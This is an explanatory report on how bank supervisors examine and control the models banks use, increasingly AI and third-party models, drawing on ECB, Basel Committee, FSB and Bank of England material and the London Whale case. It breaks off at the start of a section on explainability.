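# Whether bank supervisors can still understand, access and challenge AI models in critical processes

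## What do bank supervisors do, and what does controlling an AI model require?

Bank supervisors are public authorities that examine banks and can order them to make changes. Their first task is to keep banks safe and sound, which in practice means able to absorb losses and still repay depositors. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, just over 100 of them according to the news site Zawya, while national authorities supervise the smaller ones under ECB oversight. In the United States, three federal agencies supervise banks: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits; and a bureau of the Treasury called the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks in the United Kingdom.

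Large banks depend on models, the calculations that turn data into estimates such as the chance that a borrower will default. More and more of these models use artificial intelligence (AI), much of which outside companies build and run. Controlling a model requires understanding how it works, having access to it and its data, and testing its results independently. It is unclear how far supervisors can still do this, or make sure that banks do, when a model is very complex and runs on another company's servers.

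### What a supervisor can do

Supervisors' powers differ from country to country, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body in which supervisors agree their standards, sets a common minimum of 29 principles. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank evaluate countries against these principles, as the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, explains in *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2024).

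A supervisor's mildest tool is a request for information. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), expects supervisors to be able to demand data from a bank at any time and to have full access to its board, staff and records, including records that its service providers hold. Supervisors do some of their work off-site, by reading reports and meeting managers, and usually send a team into the bank for the rest. In 2025 the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections, which examine a bank's risks and how it controls them, and 77 investigations of the models that banks use to calculate their capital.

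Inspectors report findings, each naming a weakness, and the supervisor follows up with measures to repair it, some of them binding. Toronto Centre's *Supervision of Bank Model Risk Management* (2021) gives a worked example of findings about a model. John O'Keefe, who wrote it, took part in more than 60 examinations of models at 25 large US banks. In the example, an imaginary bank has made about 200 loans to fisheries over three years, and nine have defaulted. That is too little data for a statistical model, so the bank asks its loan officers to guess a default probability for each loan, fits a regression to the guesses, and uses the result to score new borrowers. The examiners find that the model predicts opinions rather than defaults, and that nobody can test whether the chosen borrower characteristics matter. They recommend that the bank document the guesses as expert judgement, look for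 default data from other lenders, and collect its own until it has enough. An examiner can catch this flaw without advanced mathematics by reading the model's file, provided it records where the data came from.

If the bank does not fix the problem, the ECB can use stronger powers, which its *Supervisory Manual* (2024) sets out. It can require the bank to hold more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything), restrict its business, or make it sell activities that carry too much risk. Fines can reach 10% of a year's turnover, or twice what the bank gained from the breach. As a last resort, the ECB can take away the bank's licence. For a faulty lending model, the realistic measures are much milder, perhaps extra capital until the bank has fixed the model, or a limit on the loans it may grant with it.

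### Models, and how they go wrong

In the broad sense, a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates a bank acts on. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 text, uses the word more narrowly, for complex methods that rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. This definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules such as "refuse anyone under 18".

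Model risk is the chance of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Toronto Centre illustrates it with US mortgages. In the 1990s, borrowers normally had to put down at least 5% to 10% of the price and buy insurance until they owned a larger share. Lenders dropped those requirements in the 2000s but kept estimating defaults with models that reflected the experience of the 1990s. The arithmetic may well have been correct, but the loans had changed, and the models underestimated the effect of falling house prices. The models that banks used to set their own capital had the same defect, and many banks had too little capital when the losses came.

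Validation means checking that a model is soundly built, performs as intended and has known limits. It includes a review of the design, assumptions and data, as well as outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what then happened. For example, a model might sort borrowers into three groups and predict default rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, when the actual rates turn out to be 2%, 4% and 6%. The model ranked the groups correctly but predicted only half the actual default rate for each. This may do little harm if the bank uses the model to choose between applicants, since it mainly needs to know who is riskier, but it is a serious error if the bank uses the model to decide how much money to set aside against losses. So a validator has to know what a model is for before judging whether it is good enough.

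Banks usually divide responsibility for controlling a model into three lines of defence. The first is the business, meaning the people who build the model and the managers who use it and answer for it. The second is risk control, where validators who did not help build the model review it and can refuse to approve it. The third is internal audit, which checks whether developers and validators have followed the bank's own rules but generally does not repeat the validation.

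The arrangement only works if it produces what supervisors call effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get the model changed. The Federal Reserve asks for all three together. An expert validator who reports to the head of lending is not independent, and will not get the model changed if nobody listens to them.

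### Approving a model, or judging the bank that runs it

Supervisors approve very few models themselves, mainly the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million and must hold capital equal to 8% of its loans, after weighting them for risk. At a weight of 100%, it needs €8 million. If its own model produces a weight of 50%, it needs only €4 million. Optimistic estimates save the bank money, so in the euro area it needs permission to use such a model and, as the ECB (2026) explains, to make material changes to it. However, the ECB has started to rely more on banks' own checks. Under a procedure that applies from 1 October 2026, except in sensitive cases, a bank can start using a changed credit-risk model soon after applying, provided its internal control function confirms that the model complies.

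A model that helps decide who gets a loan normally needs no such permission. One default model can serve both purposes, and approval then affects lending too. For most models, the supervisor judges whether the bank has them under control. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech on behalf of the ECB's supervisory arm, Pedro Machado (2026) said, "We do not supervise technologies"; the ECB supervises how banks apply and govern them.

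There are decent reasons for working this way. One is limited capacity, since 240 inspections and model investigations a year across just over 100 banks come to little more than two per bank, for all kinds of risk combined. Another is independence, because an examiner who tells a bank exactly how to build its model will later be assessing their own work. Toronto Centre warns both supervisors and validators about this.

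Examiners depend largely on the bank for what they know about most models. They read its development documents and validation report, and talk to the people who wrote the report. Even the depth of the review can depend on the bank's own risk rating of the model, if the supervisor agrees with it. A model that the bank has misunderstood, and therefore rated as harmless, may get little attention from anyone.

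Supervisors do not depend entirely on what banks tell them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects them to verify what banks report, through visits or outside experts, and to assess the work of internal audit before relying on it. A supervisor can also act without understanding a model better than the bank does. Machado argues that a bank does not control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms relevant to the bank's decisions. On that view, the failure to explain is itself a supervisory finding. This seems right, but it assumes that the examiner can tell a real explanation from one that only sounds good.

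### One loan decision, four ways

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a €10,000 car loan (the figures in this example are invented). The bank could reach its decision in at least four ways.

The oldest model is an in-house scorecard. The bank's statisticians take several years of past loans, note which ones defaulted, and use a regression to estimate how much each fact about a borrower shifts the odds of repayment. They then turn those estimates into points. The applicant gets 45 points for two years without a missed payment, 30 because her debts take up less than a third of her income, and 10 because she has been in her job for only a year. Her total is 85, below the pass mark of 100. Anyone can redo the sum and see that a longer spell in the job, worth 40 points, would have got her the loan.

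An in-house machine-learning model starts from the same records, perhaps with several hundred more facts about each borrower. One common method, gradient boosting, builds a small decision tree (a short chain of yes-or-no questions) that predicts defaults crudely, then adds another tree to correct some of the remaining error, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The trees' combined output gives the applicant a 6% chance of default, above the bank's limit of 5%. The bank can't look up each fact's effect in a table of points, because that effect depends on many other facts. For example, having spent only a year in the job may count heavily against someone with no savings but hardly at all against someone with plenty. The bank does, however, own the whole model.

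When a bank uses a vendor's score, it sends the applicant's details to the vendor, which may hold data on many lenders' customers, and receives a number such as 610, perhaps with a few standard reasons. The bank chooses the pass mark, but the vendor decides nearly everything else. Vendors typically treat their development data and methods as trade secrets, according to Toronto Centre. The bank's validators have to rely on the vendor's own test reports, experiments in which they vary the inputs and see how the score changes, and records of how borrowers at each score performed.

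The newest way uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. The agent relies on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that other companies build on, usually through its developer's servers. The bank's software sends the model the loan application, written instructions and a list of tools. The model returns text that specifies a next step, such as fetching a credit report. The software carries out that step and sends back the result. This loop repeats, covering steps such as checking payslips and calculating existing debt, until the model returns a recommendation with written reasons. The foundation model may not have been fitted to this bank's record of defaults, and the same application may go through different steps on another day. The written reasons are also generated text and may not match what drove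 the recommendation.

### Understanding, access and challenge

*Scaling AI in banking*, by the audit and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, divides control of AI models into three abilities. Understanding a model means knowing how it operates, including its logic, its limits and the ways it can fail. Access means being able to reach the model, its data and the infrastructure it runs on, wherever they are. Challenge means testing the model's results independently, through validation, experiments and supervisory review. The paper places explainability (how far people can say why a model produced a given output) under challenge. It fits better under understanding, because a validator can often test whether a model's predictions come true without knowing what produced them.

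Understanding, access and challenge support one another, but any one of them can fail while the others hold. In the machine-learning version of the car loan, the bank can give examiners access to the code, the data and every tree, and its validators can challenge the model by comparing predicted with actual defaults every year. Understanding may still be missing if nobody can explain in usable terms why this woman came out at 6% and not 4%.

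Now suppose the vendor's score is a plain points table. The vendor explains the table clearly but keeps the underlying data to itself. The bank understands the score and can test it against its own borrowers, but neither the bank nor its supervisor can check whether the data were good or covered people like this applicant.

Challenge can fail even for a scorecard that the bank built itself. If the bank built one for the fisheries loans, this time based on the actual defaults, a validator could understand every point and open every file. But nine defaults in 200 loans are compatible with a true default rate anywhere from about 2% to about 8%. With so little evidence, no test could show whether the scorecard's finer distinctions between borrowers are real. Challenge also fails when there is plenty of evidence but the validator has no power to get the model changed.

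The AI agent can weaken all of the abilities at once. Machado points out that generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content) often comes from a small number of outside providers and rests on large general-purpose models that are not fully transparent to their users. A bank using such an agent may know little about how the foundation model works, have no way to inspect it, and lack a long record of past decisions to test the agent against. The bank does hold its own part of the system: the instructions, the list of tools and, if it has kept one, a log of each step. Some years later, it will also have a record of which borrowers repaid.

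## How far has AI moved into critical bank processes?

Almost every large bank in the euro area now uses AI for something. In February 2026 Machado put the share at more than 85%, citing the ECB's annual data on these banks' use of new technology. By September it was above 90%, and 85% of the banks used generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a briefing for the euro area's finance ministers. There are just over 100 of these banks, so five percentage points represent only five or six banks, and the share now has little room to rise.

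The latest British figures cover more kinds of firm, including insurers and investment firms as well as banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) draws on survey answers from 196 firms, collected by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The technology news site DIGIT reports in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) that 86% of these firms used AI. The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the surveys differed in scope and in who answered. Participation was voluntary, as Berchem (2026) notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, so firms with little AI to report may have been less inclined to reply.

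These percentages are a poor measure of how much a bank relies on AI. AI matters most to supervisors in critical functions, which are activities whose failure would seriously harm the bank, its customers or the financial system, such as lending and payments at a large bank. Even in these functions, a bank can use AI without depending on it. For example, a bank that gives its loan officers a chatbot for background reading could switch it off tomorrow. Another bank may depend on an AI system that never makes a decision, because its staff can no longer get through the work without it.

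Firms' own ratings give a rough idea of how much is at stake. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality (roughly, how much a failure would matter) and 16% as high. Of all the uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

Since then, more of the important systems have come from outside suppliers. In 2024, third-party systems made up 33% of all the AI systems that firms reported and 35% of the highly material ones. By 2026, according to DIGIT, they made up 39% of all systems and 53% of the highly material ones. Different firms responded in the two years, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but reliance on suppliers appears to have grown fastest for the systems whose failure would do the most damage.

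### Lending

AI already makes some lending decisions. Several banks have AI models that approve or decline credit applications, particularly for credit cards and car loans, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. Many of these models use gradient boosting, like the second version of the car loan above, or neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple calculations that a computer has adjusted to fit past cases. Some also use information missing from an ordinary credit file, such as a borrower's cash flow.

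The ECB and national supervisors examined such models more closely in workshops with 13 of the banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that these banks mainly used models built from decision trees for both purposes. They used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. The banks had generally developed the models themselves but often ran them on an outside company's cloud. None let a model keep learning after deployment, which helps supervisors because a model they have reviewed stays the same until the bank deliberately changes it.

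In the workshops, a few banks did not seem to fully know how some of their models reached their results, and only a few effectively applied their data-quality standards to AI. According to Machado, many of the banks still told supervisors that they were well equipped to manage the risks. All of these findings depend on what the banks chose to describe, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks.

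In small-business lending, AI more often helps prepare decisions than makes them. One medium-sized bank in the FSB report built an assistant that extracts figures from a borrower's financial documents and drafts the case for or against the loan. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The assistant extracts the data with just over 80% accuracy, so the human approver still has to check the figures.

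Banks also use models to monitor loans they have already made. A large regional bank uses machine learning to find small businesses with worsening cash flow. In 2022 it identified more than 95% of the loans that went bad, and did so at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. After an alert, the bank contacts the business and may reschedule the loan. The FSB also reports that over 80% of the at-risk borrowers avoided default, but it does not give the number of false alarms or compare these borrowers with similar ones the bank did not contact. Some of those who avoided default would presumably have recovered anyway.

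### Fraud and money laundering

Banks probably depend on AI most heavily in fraud detection. A large bank handles millions of payments a day, too many for people to examine, and must decide within moments whether to let each one through. Fixed rules can do part of this work, but criminals learn to avoid them. The FSB finds that banks and payment companies widely use machine learning to analyse payments as they happen, and observes that a bank without AI may be less able to control fraud.

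The FSB gives a detailed example from an unnamed large international bank. The bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day from payments and customers' use of its website and app. It then built an AI agent that runs continuously, looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. The FSB does not describe the actual rules, but one might stop a card after several small purchases in quick succession from a new device. The bank's fraud analysts review every proposal before it takes effect.

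This agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, and the FSB partly credits the agent. The bank could fairly describe the agent as advisory in a survey, since people approve everything it proposes, but a bank can still depend on an advisory system. If the bank had to switch this one off, the existing rules would gradually go out of date, and the analysts would have to write replacements at a pace they may no longer be able to manage.

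AI also helps banks check who their customers are. A digital bank in the same report compares each new customer's photograph with others in its database, and now compares the backgrounds too. Similar backgrounds can reveal that one person controls several mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. In money-laundering investigations, some medium-sized and large institutions use generative AI to combine information from several sources and write up the case for an investigator.

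### Coding, documents and customer service

Generative AI has spread most widely in work that looks less critical. Machado identifies three main areas: IT operations, including coding and handling incidents; legal and document work, such as reviewing contracts; and tools for customer-facing staff. DIGIT reports that generative AI made up 56% of all AI systems in the 2026 British survey, and that the largest area of use was operations and IT, with about 31% of systems.

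A coding assistant makes no banking decisions, but it may well help to write software that does. If a programmer uses one to change the program that sends out payments, and a mistake gets past the bank's tests, payments could fail even though the bank has no AI in its payment system. A supervisor who asked the bank for a list of AI systems used in payments would not find the assistant on it.

Document tools can affect important decisions too. Machado mentions banks that use AI to interpret regulation, and a wrong summary of a rule could lead a bank to break it. But a lawyer can check a summary against the original text in minutes, while a default prediction can't be checked until the borrower has had time to repay.

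In customer service, AI mostly supports staff. Only 16% of the British firms that answered the full survey used AI agents to communicate with customers automatically, though 34% either did so or planned to within a year. The FSB describes a large international bank that has piloted a system for its corporate relationship managers. The system gathers news, research and the bank's own information and drafts client proposals, which has cut preparation time by about half. The bank expects to extend it to about 3,500 managers in its 2026 financial year. If the system failed, clients would get less attention, but the bank would keep operating.

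### Core financial decisions and AI agents

The FSB finds that AI models approve credit cards and car loans, but concludes that banks remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, because these carry greater risk and the models are hard to explain. Banks probably use AI for credit cards and car loans because they trust older kinds of machine learning with small, standard loans, for which they have plenty of past cases to test against. They have been slower to hand decisions to generative AI and agents.

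The British figures on agents fit this picture. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. That is 84 firms, or 43% of all 196 that took part. The firms could report several kinds of use, and DIGIT gives these shares:

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
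| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row amounts to about two firms. No more than 9% expected to be using agents within the coming year for sensitive tasks such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself.

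This caution may not last. ECB President Christine Lagarde said in a Frankfurt speech that most uses of AI in finance still involve limited autonomy, but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026).

In the United States, the OCC's May 2026 report on risks to banks supported their "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI. So far, this has mostly meant using the tools for productivity and customer service, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC added that banks "may consider expanding" their use to material financial decisions. This could be a forecast or a form of permission, but it is hardly a warning against such use, especially as the OCC also says it supports efforts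 to bring AI into banks' core functions. The reasons the FSB gives for banks' caution are largely matters of judgement, and banks may judge differently once a few competitors have gone first.

### What supervisors do not know

Most published figures are counts of banks, firms or systems. Suppose one bank uses AI only to summarise meetings, while another uses it to decide 90% of its credit card applications. Each adds one to the number of banks using AI. To judge how much a bank depends on AI, a supervisor would need to know how many decisions each system makes or influences, how much money those decisions involve, how often staff overrule the system, and how long the bank could operate without it.

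Banks may not have all of these answers themselves. Banks in the ECB's workshops reported clear benefits from AI but had trouble putting a financial value on them. According to Singh and colleagues, on-site inspections have repeatedly found the same difficulty with digital projects. Banks that can't measure the financial benefit of a system may also not have measured what losing it would cost.

Unclear definitions also make it hard to measure how many banks use AI. Many traditional scorecards use logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event such as default. Singh and colleagues note that it is not yet clear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the European Union's AI Act. One bank might therefore report a 20-year-old scorecard as AI while another leaves out an almost identical one. A change in the definition could raise or lower the reported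 share of banks using AI for credit scoring, even if no bank changed its models.

Supervisors can demand data from a bank at any time, so they could fix much of this by asking better questions. The ECB added dedicated data collections on AI in 2025 and plans a closer look at generative AI under its priorities for 2026 to 2028, according to Machado. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts common rules for banks, also covers AI in its twice-yearly survey. The spring 2026 edition, the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026), received answers from 85 banks. The EBA publishes these only in aggregate, so outsiders cannot see which banks rely on AI most.

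Better questions help less when a bank doesn't know where it uses AI. Much AI arrives inside software that a bank buys for another purpose. A supplier might add an AI feature to a document system in a routine update, and staff might start using it before the bank adds it to its list of models. Employees also use AI tools without permission, which the FSB calls "shadow AI". Of the British firms that answered the full survey, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only around half reported reviewing their AI systems periodically, according to DIGIT. At the rest, a list that was once complete could be badly out of date by the time a supervisor asks for it.

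## How did supervisors examine bank models before generative AI?

Supervisors do have a complete list of one kind of model, the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Banks need permission to use these models, so the supervisor knows that each one exists, what it covers and who is responsible for it. Supervisors examine them more thoroughly than any other models, and did so long before generative AI. The record of those examinations is a fair standard for judging what AI has changed, although most of these models used conventional statistics.

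### How a credit-risk model gets approved

Suppose a bank wants to use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs for loans to companies. For each loan, the model estimates the chance that the borrower defaults within a year, how much the borrower would owe at that point, and what share of that amount the bank would lose. If a company has a 2% chance of default and would owe €100,000, of which the bank would lose 40%, the expected loss is €800. Capital has to cover losses well above the expected loss, and a formula in the Basel rules converts the estimates into a risk weight.

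Under the Basel Committee's IRB approach, the rules for models based on a bank's internal ratings of its borrowers, the bank must demonstrate to its supervisor that it meets the requirements, when it applies and for as long as it uses the model. A bank that falls short must produce a plan to fix the shortfall or show that the effect is immaterial, while the supervisor considers whether the bank should hold extra capital. So a supervisor who can't follow a complex model can refuse permission without proving the model wrong.

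Much of the bank's evidence is in the model's documentation. For company loans, the bank must sort borrowers who have not defaulted into at least seven grades. The written criteria must be clear enough for supervisors to grade a borrower themselves and compare the result with the bank's. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) also asks that the documentation enable a qualified outsider to understand the model's assumptions and limits and to rebuild the model.

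Examiners also check whether the bank's loan records are reliable and whether its past borrowers resemble its present ones. If the bank has used default data from other lenders, it needs to know how closely those lenders' customers resemble its own. Default rates from a few good years would be too low, so the estimates have to reflect a long-run average. Where data are scarce, the bank must make its estimates more cautious.

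The bank must also use the estimates in its own business, for example when it approves loans or sets limits on them. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) explains that a bank calculating the estimates only for its supervisor could have an incentive to keep them low. If the bank also relies on them to choose borrowers, its mistakes will cost it money.

An inspection team then tests all this at the bank. The ECB's teams use standard data requests and a common set of tests. In the ECB's largest review so far, specialists from the ECB and national authorities compared each team's report with reports on other banks, so that similar faults led to similar findings. Each finding gets a severity grade, from F1 for a low impact on the bank to F4 for a very high one.

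The ECB then issues a formal decision. It may impose an obligation, which sets a deadline for a repair, or a limitation, which restricts how the bank may use the model or changes the model's results. A limitation usually stays in force until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has made the related repairs. If the bank does not comply, the ECB can withdraw its permission.

In the earlier example, a model's risk weight of 50% on €100 million of loans meant €4 million of capital. If examiners find that the model underestimates losses, a limitation might raise the weight to 60%, and the capital to €4.8 million, until the bank fixes the model. The extra capital protects depositors and gives the bank a reason to fix the model quickly.

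### The ECB's review of models already in use

Approval doesn't guarantee that a model is sound. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, critics complained that banks' internal models gave different results for reasons unrelated to risk. They also said the models were complex and opaque, which made it increasingly hard for supervisors to tell whether the models captured risk correctly. Concern about supervisors' ability to understand banks' models therefore predates banks' current use of AI.

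The ECB responded by reviewing models that banks were already using, and reported the results in *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). It started preparing in early 2016 and spent more than a year writing a guide, designing common tests and choosing models. Inspectors then carried out 200 on-site investigations between 2017 and 2019 at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all banks under direct ECB supervision. The ECB was still completing some of its decisions when it published the report in April 2021.

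The inspectors examined nearly all the trading-risk models, but there were too many credit-risk models to do the same. Of those, they chose the largest and the ones that seemed to perform worst, which together covered 66% of the lending in scope.

The review produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, though some came from a separate examination of how banks governed their models. About 30% were severe (F3 or F4). For models of loans to households and small businesses, 67% of investigations led to at least one severe finding about the estimated chance of default. Where inspectors reviewed the estimated share of a loan that the bank would lose, 95% of investigations led to at least one severe finding about that estimate. Results were no better for models covering large companies and other borrowers who rarely default. Some banks had so little suitable data that they had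 not based their loss estimates on actual losses.

The findings had a large effect on capital. Of the 253 decisions that followed, 74% contained at least one limitation. The ECB estimated that the limitations, together with model changes it approved during the investigations, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by those models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion of extra capital. The typical bank's main capital ratio (its best-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) fell by about half a percentage point.

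The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their internal models, subject to these corrections. The results are good evidence that supervisors could examine a model's workings, find specific faults and quantify their effects. They are also evidence that serious faults had remained after earlier approvals, and usually after the banks' own validation too. The number of findings probably overstates how careless the banks had been, because some arose from unclear rules or from national supervisors' differing interpretations of them.

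The project was also slow. It took five years, and banks had more than 18 months to comply with about a third of the obligations. Such delays are tolerable for a model that changes only when the bank decides to change it, but the developer of a foundation model may release several new versions in that time.

### The traffic-light test

Supervisors can also judge a model by its results. The Basel Committee has had a standard method for doing this with trading-risk models since 1996. These models estimate the bank's value at risk, a loss that its trading positions should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate for a day is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, that day counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

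A single year may differ from the average through luck alone. An accurate model has no exceptions in about 8% of years (0.99^250) and four or fewer in about 89%, so it has five or more in about 11%. If the true chance of an exceptional loss is 2% a day, twice what the model assumes, the model should average five exceptions a year, but it will still have four or fewer in about 44% of years.

The current version of the test, in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, sorts the results into three zones: green for up to four exceptions, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The Committee's probabilities show how often models of different quality would land in each zone:

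| True daily chance of an exceptional loss | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee rejected a single pass mark because one low enough to catch most of the 2% models would also fail a large share of the accurate ones. Instead, a bank's capital requirement for trading risk rises with the number of exceptions. The requirement includes a multiplier that is normally 1.5 but rises to 1.7 at five exceptions and 2.0 at ten, so a bank in the red zone needs a third more capital than one in the green zone.

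The bank has to count exceptions in two ways, and the higher count applies. One count uses its actual profits and losses, and the other uses the profit or loss it would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. Actual results alone could mislead because steady fee income can hide trading losses that the model should have predicted. They can also make a good model look bad if traders lose money on positions they took after the model ran.

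In the amber zone, the backtesting numbers don't show whether the model is wrong, so the supervisor needs an explanation. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) puts the burden of proof on the bank, which should explain each exception. Some exceptions have innocent causes, such as bad luck or unusually turbulent markets. The most worrying causes are basic errors, such as the Committee's example of a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225. A loss far above the estimate is also more alarming than one just above it.

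The supervisor can run this test without understanding the model, as long as the bank's daily records are accurate. But the test misses many faulty models even with 250 results a year, and it assumes that one day's result does not affect the next. Loan models are harder to test this way. Each loan gives only one result a year, default or no default, and defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so data on thousands of loans may cover only one or two bad periods.

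### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan, the largest US bank, made a division error much like the one in the Committee's example. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, had built huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders nicknamed the London trader responsible for these positions the "London Whale".

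In January 2012 these positions pushed the office over its value-at-risk limit. At the end of that month the bank brought in a new model, which halved the office's reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach and left room for more trading. The bank withdrew the model in May and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on the positions.

JPMorgan's own inquiry, published in 2013, found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 102, the correct answer is 2 divided by 101, or about 2%. The spreadsheet would have given 2 divided by 202, or about 1%. The mistake made markets look roughly half as volatile as they were.

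Someone who opened the spreadsheet and checked the formula could have found this fault. Comparing daily losses with the model's estimates might also have revealed it. If value at risk is half what it should be, and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about one day in eight instead of one in 100. The bank would see this within weeks if it tested the office separately. The main Basel test covers a bank's trading as a whole over the previous 12 months, so it could easily miss a fault in one office that had lasted only a few months.

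The official inquiries also blamed the supervisors. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the OCC had received reports of repeated breaches of the office's risk limits but had not investigated them. The OCC also did not notice when some of the bank's regular reports on the office stopped arriving. The subcommittee also found that the bank had withheld information from the OCC and misled it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had identified risks in the office years earlier but had not carried out an examination its staff had recommended.

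The OCC had the legal power to demand the model, and its examiners could have understood the faulty formula. They did not challenge it because nobody followed up the warnings in time. Supervisors have missed simple errors in models they could examine, so blaming AI for every future failure of this kind would be wrong.

### Vendor models and machine learning

Supervisors also had a rule for models that banks bought from vendors. Under the Basel Committee's standards for credit-risk models, a vendor's claim that its technology is proprietary does not exempt the model from documentation or any other requirement. The vendor and the bank must satisfy the supervisor, or the bank can't use the model to calculate its capital requirements.

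The ECB says a bank's contract with a vendor should give supervisors full and timely access to the information they need, including all the details of how the vendor developed the model, and require the vendor to help the bank answer supervisors' questions. The bank should also keep enough knowledge in-house to take over the work in an emergency. These expectations apply to models that a bank uses to calculate its capital requirements. They would not cover the vendor's score in the car-loan example if the bank used it only to choose borrowers. The supervisor would then have to rely on its more general powers over suppliers.

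In July 2025 the ECB (2025) published a revised guide with a chapter clarifying how banks may use machine learning in internal models. The 2026 edition keeps this chapter. It covers techniques that are hard to explain and that have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear relationships or may need large amounts of data. The chapter excludes logistic regression, and therefore traditional scorecards, but would normally cover a gradient-boosting model.

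The ECB allows these techniques but expects a bank to justify the added complexity with better performance or better decisions. If a gradient-boosting model predicts defaults only slightly better than a scorecard, the bank may struggle to defend it. Changing from a mostly traditional model to a mostly machine-learning one generally counts as a material change, which needs the ECB's permission.

Banks must show that their estimates are plausible and intuitive. Where the link between a model's inputs and its output is not straightforward, the ECB expects them to use explanation methods that show how much each factor matters across all borrowers and how much the main factors contributed to each prediction. Validators must check both the model and the explanation methods at least once a year. Staff who overrule the model need to understand what drove its result, and if they overrule it very often,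 the bank should consider whether the model's design is wrong.

Some machine-learning models update themselves as new data come in. Banks that use such a model have to justify it, monitor it and prevent it from making material changes automatically. They also have to watch for small updates that add up to a material change. Otherwise, the model in use could gradually become quite different from the one the ECB approved.

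An outsider must still be able to rebuild the model, and the ECB has adapted this older demand to machine learning. Training often involves random choices, such as which records to use for each decision tree, so the same data can produce a slightly different model each time. The ECB therefore expects the bank to store the "seeds" (the starting values for generating random numbers) and, in some cases, the exact order of the training records. A bank that has built its own gradient-boosting model can do this fairly easily. The chapter does not mention generative AI, but a bank could hardly do the same for a foundation model, because the developer holds the training data and the record of how it trained the model.

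## Can supervisors understand why an AI model gives the output it does?

A bank can rebuild its gradient-boosting model exactly from the stored seeds and still have little idea why the model gave the woman who wanted a car loan a 6% chance of default. Supervisors need to know what drove a result to judge whether a model refuses people for good reasons. How much they can find out depends mainly on the kind of model. They can read a scorecard directly. For boosted trees, they have to rely on explanation methods, which give useful but approximate results that sometimes contradict each other. For a foundation model, nobody, including the company that built it, can yet produce explanations that a supervisor could safely rely on.

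### What there is to read

A scorecard is a table of perhaps 15 rows that shows the whole calculation. An examiner can see that time in the job earns between 10 and 40 points, ask why the range is so wide, and notice an odd row, such as one that gives extra points for missed payments. As with every model, the table doesn't show whether the data behind it were any good.

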